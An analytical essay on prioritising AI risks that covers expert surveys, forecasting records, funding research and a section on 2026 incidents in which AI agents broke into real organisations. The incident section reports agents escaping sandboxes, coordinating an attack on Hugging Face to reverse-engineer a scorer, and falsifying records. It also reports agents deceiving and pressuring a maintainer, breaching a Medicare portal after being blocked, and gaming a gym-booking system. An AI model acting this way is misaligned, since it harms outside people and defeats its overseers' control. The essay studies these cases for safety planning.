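Most later surveys are about how large the overall risk is or when powerful AI will arrive. For instance, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they were concerned or sceptical. The most useful successor to the 2020 survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

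Panellists estimated how much harm each risk in their own area of expertise would do by 2030 if governments and companies took no additional measures against it. On average, they put the probability of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for centralisation of power, and 16.6% for competition between developers or states. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily. For example, the interval is 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.1% to 24.8% for centralisation of power.

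Saeri and colleagues also asked every panellist to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of panellists chose it, roughly twice the 12.5% or so expected if everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random. Some risks ranked differently depending on the question. For example, unsafe overreliance on AI was eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity.

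The 2020 and 2025 surveys are too different to show whether experts have become less concerned about misalignment, which accounted for half of the median respondent's probability in 2020 and was not among the five most severe risks in 2025. The 2020 respondents all worked on AI safety or governance and considered only existential catastrophes, at any date. The 2025 Delphi panel was broader, looked five years ahead, and counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, a threshold that Hurricane Katrina would have met. A change of threshold can affect estimates more than a change of opinion does. According to Saeri and colleagues, earlier tournaments produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, partly because one of them set its threshold at 800 million deaths.

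The ranking is also hard to use for setting a budget because its entries are not all threat models. "Dangerous capabilities" includes harm from malicious users, misaligned systems and accidents. Competition between developers makes several pathways more likely but is not itself a pathway. A funder who decided to concentrate on the top-ranked risk would still have to choose a pathway.

Panellists gave a second set of estimates, assuming that governments and companies would make cost-effective efforts to reduce each risk. The probability of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and for competition, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, 8 for misalignment and 7 for power centralisation. These reductions are closer to what a funder needs than the original probabilities, because they roughly estimate how much such efforts would lower each risk. But they are too similar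 to give much reason to favour one risk. Saeri and colleagues also warn that larger risks had further to fall, and that panellists may have imagined quite different measures. The study did not collect estimates of how hard each risk would be to reduce.

Both surveys suffer from selection bias. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* noted that people who think advanced AI is distant are less likely to become AI safety leaders, while those worried about present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and don't attend the same meetings. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The resulting inflation matters mainly if it is uneven across risks. It could be uneven because different panellists rated different risks, with between 34 and 163 people for each, so a particularly anxious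 group of specialists could push its own subject up the ranking.

Between 2020 and 2025, the lists grew longer, and experts still did not agree on one pathway. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation than about risks such as cybercrime, which offer past cases to learn from.

### Capabilities, dates and pathways

People who disagree about whether AI is predictable may have different kinds of forecast in mind. A capability forecast predicts how well AI will perform a task by a given time, such as the best score on a mathematics test at the end of next year. A date forecast predicts when AI will reach a given level of performance. A pathway forecast predicts who or what will cause harm, and by which steps. Planners need capability and date forecasts to know how soon a defence must be ready, and pathway forecasts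 to know which defence to build.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* provides the best evidence on capabilities. It scored a survey of 421 people who forecast AI progress in 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Some questions were about benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems), and others were about AI's effects on the world. Where the survey updated a starting figure, the table gives the later one.

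| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
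| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The first two forecasts were almost exactly right, and the next two were fairly close. The forecasters did worse on cybersecurity, partly because some expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. They underestimated revenue by nearly half and expected about three times as much public concern as there was. Epoch AI suggests the forecasters had better data to extrapolate from for benchmarks than for AI's effects on the world.

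Other forecasters made larger errors, in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. At that rate, a development that the scenario placed ten months ahead would take about fifteen. The 65% figure averages across categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, which the group considers misleading because seven of the fifteen concerned computing power. It judged most of the scenario's non-numerical predictions to be on pace, including the prediction that computer-using AI assistants would impress people in demonstrations but struggle to attract users.

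The Forecasting Research Institute found that a broader group of experts made the opposite error and underestimated progress. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was only five of fifteen problems, and that earlier models had together solved three of the fifteen. The jump was therefore smaller than it looks, though the institute had also seen experts underestimate progress on three other benchmarks.

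The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022, included both subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions as of mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate on these questions, and both underestimated AI progress, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both also did much better than educated members of the public. Expertise and forecasting skill are therefore useful, but the results give no reason to trust one group over the other about AI.

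Predicting when AI will reach a level of capability is harder than predicting the level. In the programming forecast, the median expert's figure for 2030 was reasonable, but a model reached it about five years early. Forecasts of future dates also vary. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the median expert expects this by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

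Sarma and colleagues describe even less stable answers to broader questions. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The same respondents put the full automation of human labour in 2116, although the two milestones sound similar. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power as a robust signal and specific dates as a weak one.

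### From capabilities to pathways

No one has scored a forecast of how AI would cause a catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened. If people responded to such a forecast by building a defence that worked, the forecast would look wrong afterwards.

The closest available test is another part of the 2025 survey, which asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings for four kinds of risk. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Such forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the result, so lower is better. These three forecasts score 0.258 ((0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) ÷ 3), slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

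Three questions about one company's ratings are far too few to show that people can't forecast risks. In the largest miss, many forecasters doubted that a model could give non-experts real help with such weapons, but Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5.2 probably can. The fourth question, about AI's ability to persuade people, had no answer because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework's list of threats during the year.

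Yearly predictions about the AI industry have a mixed record too. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. This record is hard to judge without knowing how likely each event seemed beforehand.

Correctly predicting AI capabilities gives limited support to a forecast about threat pathways, because different pathways often need the same capabilities. Both a loss of control and an AI-enabled cyberattack would probably require AI that is very good at writing software. A forecaster who correctly predicts such AI has shown that both are closer, but not which is more likely. Similarly, the predictions that *AI 2027* makes for 2025 mostly concern capabilities, computing power and money, which would look much the same whether the story ended in an AI takeover, a dictatorship or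 a terrorist attack.

The scenario overestimated the leading company's advantage over its rivals, putting it at three to nine months, while the AI Futures Project now puts the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. The smaller gap could change how harm comes about, since a close race makes it harder for one company to dominate the rest but may leave all of them less time for safety work. The error could therefore reasonably reassure a planner worried about concentration of power and trouble one worried about misalignment.

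Capability forecasts help planners choose between pathways when one needs a capability that the others don't. Suppose a planner gives a 30% chance that AI will soon offer novices real help with biological weapons, a 10% chance that someone would then use it in an attack, and a 20% chance that the attack would succeed. The overall chance of a successful attack is 0.6% (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2). If AI then gains the capability, the figure rises to 2%, and biological defence deserves a larger share of the budget. However, the planner has learned nothing about the other two probabilities, which depend on the attackers' motives and skill. American aviation analysts misjudged attackers' motives before September 11.

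### Whether better than chance is good enough

Advocates of a targeted strategy can reply that even an inaccurate forecast is useful if it is better than chance. Someone who must bet on one of five horses should use a tip that is right 30% of the time, because a random choice would be right only 20% of the time.

This is a good argument for using forecasts to choose among named threats, but it doesn't show that the funder should choose a named threat over generic capacity. A forecast that is right 30% of the time does better than chance, but 30% is still below the break-even probability in the earlier payoff table.

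The reply also leaves open how far to concentrate. Suppose one of five threats will arrive, all are equally tractable, and returns are logarithmic, as in the model behind the Principle of Proportionality. If pᵢ is the true probability of threat i and qᵢ is its share of the budget, the loss from dividing the money badly is the sum of pᵢ × log(pᵢ/qᵢ). A larger budget would make up for a worse division, so we can express this loss as an amount of money.

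If one threat has a probability of 30% and the other four have 17.5% each, moving from an equal split to the ideal one is worth about as much as a 3% larger budget. If the first threat's probability is 70%, the move is worth as much as a 79% larger budget. But a funder who believes the 70% forecast when the threats are in fact equally likely does as badly as if they had lost 41% of their budget. Wrongly believing the 30% forecast is equivalent to losing only about 2.5%. A weak forecast therefore justifies a small tilt towards the threat it ranks first. Anyone who wants to spend most of a budget on that threat needs to show that the forecast deserves high confidence, and neither the surveys nor the scored forecasts come close to showing that.

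Funders could improve this evidence fairly cheaply. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones and questions about how the outcome would change if governments or companies acted differently. Forecasters could predict whether a criminal group will use AI agents to shut down a hospital within two years, or whether an AI system will copy itself to outside computers without permission. Each event would be an early step on a different pathway, and the results would soon show whose judgement about pathways is worth following.

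## AI incidents of 2026 compared with earlier threat models

Several times in 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations without anyone asking them to. An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task by operating a browser, a command line or other software. None of the incidents came close to a catastrophe, but planners can use them as an imperfect test of pathway forecasts by comparing them with threat models written beforehand.

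An incident is foreseen in kind if earlier work described the same type of failure. It is also foreseen in route if earlier work described who would act, where the failure would start and roughly how it would unfold.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can attack software before deciding what safeguards they need. In one test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. In July 2026, the agents worked in sandboxes, computer environments cut off from the internet, and could fetch software only from a shared internal server. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping hackers, to measure the models' full ability.

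Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI says in a technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. When agents later began to communicate, those 198 made up 93% of the tasks they discussed, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as each of the other 700.

The trouble began two months earlier, in training, when an agent that could not find a file in May left a note on the shared server asking others to upload it. Other agents began leaving notes too. Later that month agents used the server to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed. In late June agents gained administrator rights over the server. A security alert led responders to the test behind the activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. When the server failed on 4 July, responders found the intrusion, rebuilt the server and removed some of the agents'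 access. The tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had found another way onto the internet.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the records of about 1,300 agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents found login credentials exposed online and combined them with flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on its servers and copied four private code repositories.

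The two reports give different motives for the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to copy. METR found that they had worked out within hours how to generate the flags, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. They believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method, but OpenAI had never built that check. The motive matters for prevention, because keeping answers off the internet would do little to stop agents that already have them.

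METR also describes a division of labour that nobody at OpenAI had designed. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents risked their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the rest. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. About 7% of the records contained false entries, which agents had made while testing ways to disguise how they got a flag.

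### Anthropic, AISI and Medicare

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, and Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of these runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test environment.

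In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and Claude attacked the real company. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The oldest of the three models also concluded that its target was real, in all four of its runs, but continued each time.

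The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs comparing two versions of a simulated network. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used several fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it thought several cases came close to causing it. The rates of misbehaviour (8% of AISI's runs and 0.004% of Anthropic's) are not comparable because the two organisations set up their tests very differently.

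The Australian case began in June with a research task rather than a hacking test. An OpenAI agent was looking into public spending on medicine when a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance programme, blocked its access to some information. The agent broke in and saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Ministers called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach might not have come to light if OpenAI had not disclosed it.

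In a smaller Australian case, which arose in ordinary use, an AI assistant that was asked to book gym classes altered the booking system to reserve them earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate, which advises on cyber security, linked this to a risk its guidance had already described (ASD, 2026). The case is important despite the trivial harm because AISI had seen no clear sign of such behaviour outside testing.

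### What earlier work had described

Most of these cases involve reward hacking, in which a system achieves a measured result in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI gave a well-known example in 2016, when an agent playing a boat-racing game scored points by going in circles instead of finishing the race. By summer 2026 there was also plenty of evidence from real use. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions* relays a Guardian report of nearly 700 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which agents acted against their users' orders.

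| Incident | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Foreseen in kind only | Reward hacking and escape from a sandbox were familiar risks. The new part was hundreds of supposedly isolated agents organising an attack on another company. |
| Anthropic's tests | Foreseen in kind only | Faulty set-ups and unauthorised access were familiar. The new part was models attacking real companies after testers had told them everything was simulated. |
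| AISI's tests | Foreseen in kind only | Theorists had described AI that deceives people to reach a goal. AISI did not expect internet access meant for downloading tools to lead to it. |
| Medicare portal | Foreseen in kind and route | One agent met a refusal and took a forbidden shortcut, much as work on reward hacking would predict. |
| Gym booking | Foreseen in kind and route | Official guidance had warned of agents using loopholes in this way. |

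All five incidents had been foreseen, but four began inside tests run by a developer or a safety institute. Laboratories' capability thresholds focus on customers and thieves who might gain access to a model. In the Hugging Face incident, the people with access were evaluators testing how dangerous the model was. Anthropic now says that a test with only fictional targets can look low-risk, and that the company must change how it models such threats.

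OpenAI and AISI had both foreseen this kind of risk. OpenAI built its sandboxes partly to prevent unauthorised outside connections. AISI had considered the risk of internet access, judged it acceptable for earlier models, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Their mistakes were in ranking known threats and updating those rankings, like the mistakes of the aviation analysts before September 11, so a longer list of threat models would not have corrected them.

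The classification also depends on how much detail a route must include. The Hugging Face case fits an old idea, "an AI escapes from its test environment and attacks outsiders", in both kind and route. But nobody had predicted the case in more detail, with hundreds of agents attacking a company to learn about a check that did not exist. Anyone classifying incidents afterwards can therefore choose the description that suits their argument. The Medicare classification is the most debatable, because a stricter judge would ask for an earlier warning about agents breaking into websites they had only been asked to read.

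The incidents involve more than one of the categories that planners use to divide work. DeepMind's researchers, for example, left most mistakes to ordinary safety engineering. Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But an open internet connection did harm only because the models kept looking for a way to finish the task, and one of them continued after identifying the target as real. A team responsible only for mistakes or only for misalignment would have missed one of these two causes.

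The incidents are also mixed evidence for Boaz Barak's idea of bounded misalignment. The agents' misbehaviour stayed related to their tasks, as he would expect. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But Barak did not expect systems with different instructions to collude, and these agents had many different tasks. They did share an interest in fooling the scorer, which an AI assigned to monitor them would not. Barak's proposal to have AI systems watch one another may therefore still work, but it needs testing on groups of agents that can communicate.

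Five incidents are too few to show that unforeseen kinds of failure are rare. Even if 45% of all incidents were of an unforeseen kind, there would be about a 5% chance that all five would be of foreseen kinds (0.55⁵). The five are also far from independent, because three came from hacking tests with filters switched off, and some of the same models appeared in more than one incident. Searches for incidents may also have made them look more alike. Anthropic searched specifically for models that had reached the internet from sealed environments, as OpenAI's had, and such a search can easily miss other kinds of failure.

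Much of the information comes from the companies involved. OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR did not check OpenAI's account. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the records, and could not rule out that the model had misled it. Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Hugging Face seems unlikely to have taken part in one, because it reported the attack before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. OpenAI noticed the attack only after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

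The incidents are useful evidence about what agents do when something blocks their task. They are much weaker evidence about AI that pursues long-term aims of its own, and they provide almost no evidence about biological attack or concentration of power.

### Which responses depended on a threat model

Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials, as it would after an attack by human criminals. AISI's first alert came from general monitoring of data leaving its systems, and staff ended every run within an hour.

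Pausing was an equally generic response. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible on 25 July. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations the day it first saw signs of trouble. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, also records a temporary halt in training.

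Sharing information probably achieved the most for its cost. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and identified all three of its incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April, and the two affected organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. OpenAI's review of its own past runs uncovered the Medicare breach, and by October the company had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. That review cost more than $500,000 a day, but the announcement that prompted Anthropic's search cost almost nothing. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

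Generic capacity worked less well when staff did not understand what they were seeing. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the attack, and responders found the message board. After the server failed, they treated the problem as a software flaw, repaired it, told the manufacturer and restarted the tests. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see at the time why it mattered that agents were communicating. A threat model that included coordination between agents would have given them a reason to keep the tests off.

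The Australian government's simpler problem was that OpenAI's warning was slow to reach the right people. OpenAI sent it to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found it about 36 hours later. The warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute, according to documents released in November and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. An agreed contact for AI incidents would have prevented most of that delay, whatever kind of incident it was. The government is considering a requirement that companies report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

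Other fixes depend on knowing the threat. OpenAI already used monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but mainly on internal coding work. It now applies them to training and testing, and says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That claim is plausible but probably flattering, because OpenAI expanded the system after studying the attack. AISI is adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution. These checks take little effort, but they make sense only to someone who knows what impossible tasks can lead to.

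OpenAI and Anthropic built the filters on their released models to stop people from misusing AI. The evaluators had switched these filters off for the tests, but both companies say the filters would have caught or blocked much of what the agents did on their own. A targeted defence can therefore help against a threat it was not designed for.

The same kind of filter hindered the response to the attack. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse it with commercial AI models, the safeguards could not distinguish the staff from attackers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The staff instead used an open-weight Chinese model, run on their own machines, to reconstruct about 17,600 events. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders more access to its models.

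## Research on concentrating or dispersing science funding

When OpenAI's responders restarted the hacking tests, they lacked a specialist's understanding of why it mattered that agents were communicating. But there are too few people to have specialists for every threat, and advocates of concentration warn that trying to cover them all dilutes the effort. Whether they are right depends partly on whether research teams need a critical mass to work well, and most of the evidence on that comes from studies of how governments fund science.

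### Twelve researchers and six threats

Suppose an institute has twelve researchers and faces six threats, with probabilities of 40%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 10% and 5%. Whichever threat arrives would do 100 points of harm. A team of fewer than four achieves nothing. A team of four averts 50 points of harm from its threat, and each extra person averts another 2.5 points, up to 70 points for a team of twelve.

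| How the institute divides its researchers | Points averted on average |
|---|---|
| Two on each of the six threats | 0 |
| Twelve on the likeliest threat | 28 |
| Six on each of the two likeliest | 33 |
| Eight on the likeliest and four on the second | 34 |
| Four on each of the three likeliest | 37.5 |

The best plan is partly concentrated. It divides the twelve researchers among three threats and assigns no one to the other three, which together account for 25% of the probability. If that 25% stayed fixed, the most likely threat would need a probability of about 54% before assigning all twelve researchers to it did more good than splitting them into three teams.

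The result depends heavily on the threshold. If pairs could achieve something, two people on each threat would beat the three teams once each pair averted more than 37.5% of the harm from its threat, which is three-quarters of what a team of four averts. A larger institute with 24 researchers could give every threat a team of four and avert 50 points, so a threshold this low is mainly a problem for small programmes.

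An institute that is unsure of the minimum effective team size should make its teams somewhat larger than its best guess. If teams need five or six people, three teams of four achieve nothing, while two teams of six may still avert 33 points. A 12% chance that teams need to be that large would make the two plans equally good (0.88 × 37.5 = 33).

### Whether research groups have a critical mass

Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, looked for group-size thresholds in data from the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, which graded the work of university research groups. They converted the grades into a quality score with the formula England used to allocate research money, and compared each group's score with its size.

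The 45 groups in applied mathematics ranged from one person to about 80. Quality rose with size up to about 12.5 people and much more slowly after that. Kenna and Berche found a similar slowdown in most other subjects, at different group sizes. They explain that colleagues improve one another's work, but each person can collaborate closely with only a limited number of others.

Kenna and Berche define critical mass as the size a small group must reach before a new recruit adds more to total output there than in a large group. In a hypothetical subject, a group's quality is 10 plus 2 for each member, up to twelve members, and stays at 34 in larger groups. Total output is quality times size. A recruit then adds 24 to the output of a group of three (from 48 to 72), 52 to that of a group of ten (from 300 to 352), and 34 to that of a large group. The critical mass here is about six people, half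 the size at which quality stops rising.

Kenna and Berche put the minimum viable size of a research group at about 6 people in applied mathematics, 10 in biology, 13 in physics and 20 in medical sciences. In pure mathematics, where people often work alone, it was two or fewer. For computer science, the subject closest to much of AI safety, values of about 6, 16 and 25 fitted the data almost equally well. Kenna and Berche suspect that this is because the subject combines several kinds of work with different needs. An AI safety funder could therefore use these results to justify very different team sizes.

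These thresholds are also less sharp than the one in the illustration. Kenna and Berche calculated the critical mass from the position of the bend, and they did not observe that groups below it achieve nothing. In the imaginary subject, a group of three still produces 48 units. Dividing researchers into small groups can still reduce output substantially, since four groups of three would produce 192 units in total and one group of twelve would produce 408.

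The correlation between group size and quality may exaggerate the benefit of size, because good groups attract money and staff. Kenna and Berche argue that if this were the main cause, quality would keep rising with size instead of levelling off. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, since a good department may stop growing for lack of posts. *Academic research groups* (2015), a later paper that defends the same model, acknowledges that multiple citation analyses have found no evidence for the traditional idea that groups must pass a size threshold to do acceptable work.

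The findings of other studies conflict. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reports that studies generally find a threshold at around five to eight members, with no conclusive evidence that larger groups are more efficient. It also cites a study of Norwegian microbiologists that found no correlation between group size and productivity. A minimum team size of four is plausible but not established.

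### Few large grants or many small ones

Studies of grant size mostly favour spreading money. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) examined 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution. It compared each researcher's grants from the country's main science funder with their number of papers, total citations to those papers, citations to their most-cited paper, and number of highly cited papers.

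If impact is proportional to funding raised to a power b, a b below 1 means diminishing returns. When impact was measured by number of papers, b was 0.40 in animal biology, 0.39 in ecology and 0.84 in chemistry. Doubling an animal biologist's grant was therefore associated with about 32% more papers (2^0.4 = 1.32). Only one of the twelve estimates was above 1 (1.14, for citations to chemists' papers), and the difference from 1 was not statistically significant. Funding explained only 3% to 28% of the variation in impact between researchers.

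Fortin and Currie also compared one researcher on twice the average grant with two researchers on average grants. The better-funded researcher's best paper received 14% fewer citations, on average, than the pair's best paper, and the pair produced 20% more highly cited papers. Researchers whose grants grew did not publish more as a result. If funders can't tell in advance who will do the best work, they get more chances to find it by supporting more people.

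Extra money seemed to make no difference below a threshold of about $16,000 to $25,000 a year, though the sample was too small to confirm this. When Fortin and Currie left out researchers below that level, the exponent b for the number of papers rose to 0.98 in animal biology and 1.12 in chemistry. The number of papers then rose roughly in proportion to funding, so neither a few large grants nor many small ones had a clear advantage on that measure. The results for highly cited papers better support their case for small grants.

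*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) screened 3,567 articles and reviewed 92 papers in detail. Nineteen of these measured how research performance varied with grant size. In 17 of the 19, larger grants were associated with worse performance, made no difference, or brought stagnant or diminishing returns above some level. The other two found that more funding was associated with better results, but did not check whether the gains tailed off.

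The funding level at which returns diminish varied widely between studies. One study of American medical research found only modest gains once a laboratory had more than about $250,000 to $300,000, and falling output above $750,000. Another found diminishing returns for basic research only in grants above about $4.5 million. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large. Most of the studies measured papers or citations, and the literature focuses heavily on North America and biomedicine.

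These findings seem to contradict Kenna and Berche, who found that people do better work in larger groups, but they could both be true because the studies measured different things. Kenna and Berche counted colleagues in the same university, while Fortin and Currie counted money given to individual researchers, most of whom presumably had colleagues nearby whatever the size of their grant. If both results are true, a funder should give separate grants to people who work near one another.

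Studies of grant size do not compare funding few topics with funding many. A funder could give six small grants to six teams that all work on biological attack, which would disperse the money but still concentrate on one threat. The evidence that several teams do better than one therefore supports covering several threats only indirectly.

### Small teams and original ideas

Some advocates of small teams argue that large teams refine existing ideas while small teams produce new ones. This would matter for AI safety if the field still lacks the ideas it needs. The best-known evidence is *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), which analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The version published in *Nature* in 2019 covered more than 65 million.

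Wu and colleagues used a disruption index, which runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, because it seems to have replaced that work. It scores low if later papers cite both. As teams grew from one person to fifty, the disruption of their papers fell by 70%. Lone authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to write one among the 5% most disruptive. Nearly two-thirds of the effect of team size remained when they compared the same scientists working in teams of different sizes.

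Two findings weaken the case for small grants in AI safety. First, computing was one of the few exceptions to the pattern of smaller teams producing more disruptive work, perhaps because the data left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work. Second, small teams funded by major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that cautious reviewers, or the need to keep to a plan, may remove the small teams' advantage. A funder who wants original ideas may therefore have to give small teams more freedom as well as money.

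Critics have since disputed the main finding. One group found that larger teams were more disruptive after adjusting for the length of reference lists and the number of citations. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that the critics had counted only five years of citations. With the same adjustments and at least ten years of citations, small teams were again more disruptive, because their work takes longer to attract notice. If that is right, the benefit of small teams may come too late for planners who expect dangerous AI within a few years.

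A stronger challenge came in October 2026, when Huang and Xie published *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They examined 47 million papers and found that larger teams cite more references. This automatically lowers their score on the disruption index, because a later paper is more likely to cite at least one of those references too. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length, larger teams scored as more disruptive, whether citations were counted over two years or thirty.

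Deleting references may overcorrect. A later paper that cites both a large team's work and one of the deleted references can now count as citing none of the earlier work the team built on. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which earlier papers count, and they don't claim that adding authors makes work more disruptive.

They also propose a new index, which compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. It rises from 0.19 for lone authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It is also much better than the old index at identifying Nobel Prize papers and other recognised breakthroughs, but this may be partly because heavily cited papers tend to score higher. If 90 later papers cite only the new work, 10 cite both and 100 cite only the reference, the score is 0.4 ((90 − 10) ÷ 200). If 9 cite only the new work, 1 cites both and 100 still cite only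 the reference, the score is 0.07 ((9 − 1) ÷ 110). Prize-winning papers tend to be heavily cited, and so do papers by large teams.

Huang and Xie have shown that the old index is a poor basis for comparing teams of different sizes. It is less clear that large teams are more original. For now, AI safety funders have no good reason to choose a team's size based on its expected originality.

### The cost of moving scientists

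Planners who concentrate on one threat may later have to move people to another. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to change what scientists study. He used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sometimes sets aside money for proposals on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children.

According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), scientists mostly applied for funding when the topic was close to their existing work. Being among the closest 1% of scientists raised the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. The amount of money offered had a much smaller effect.

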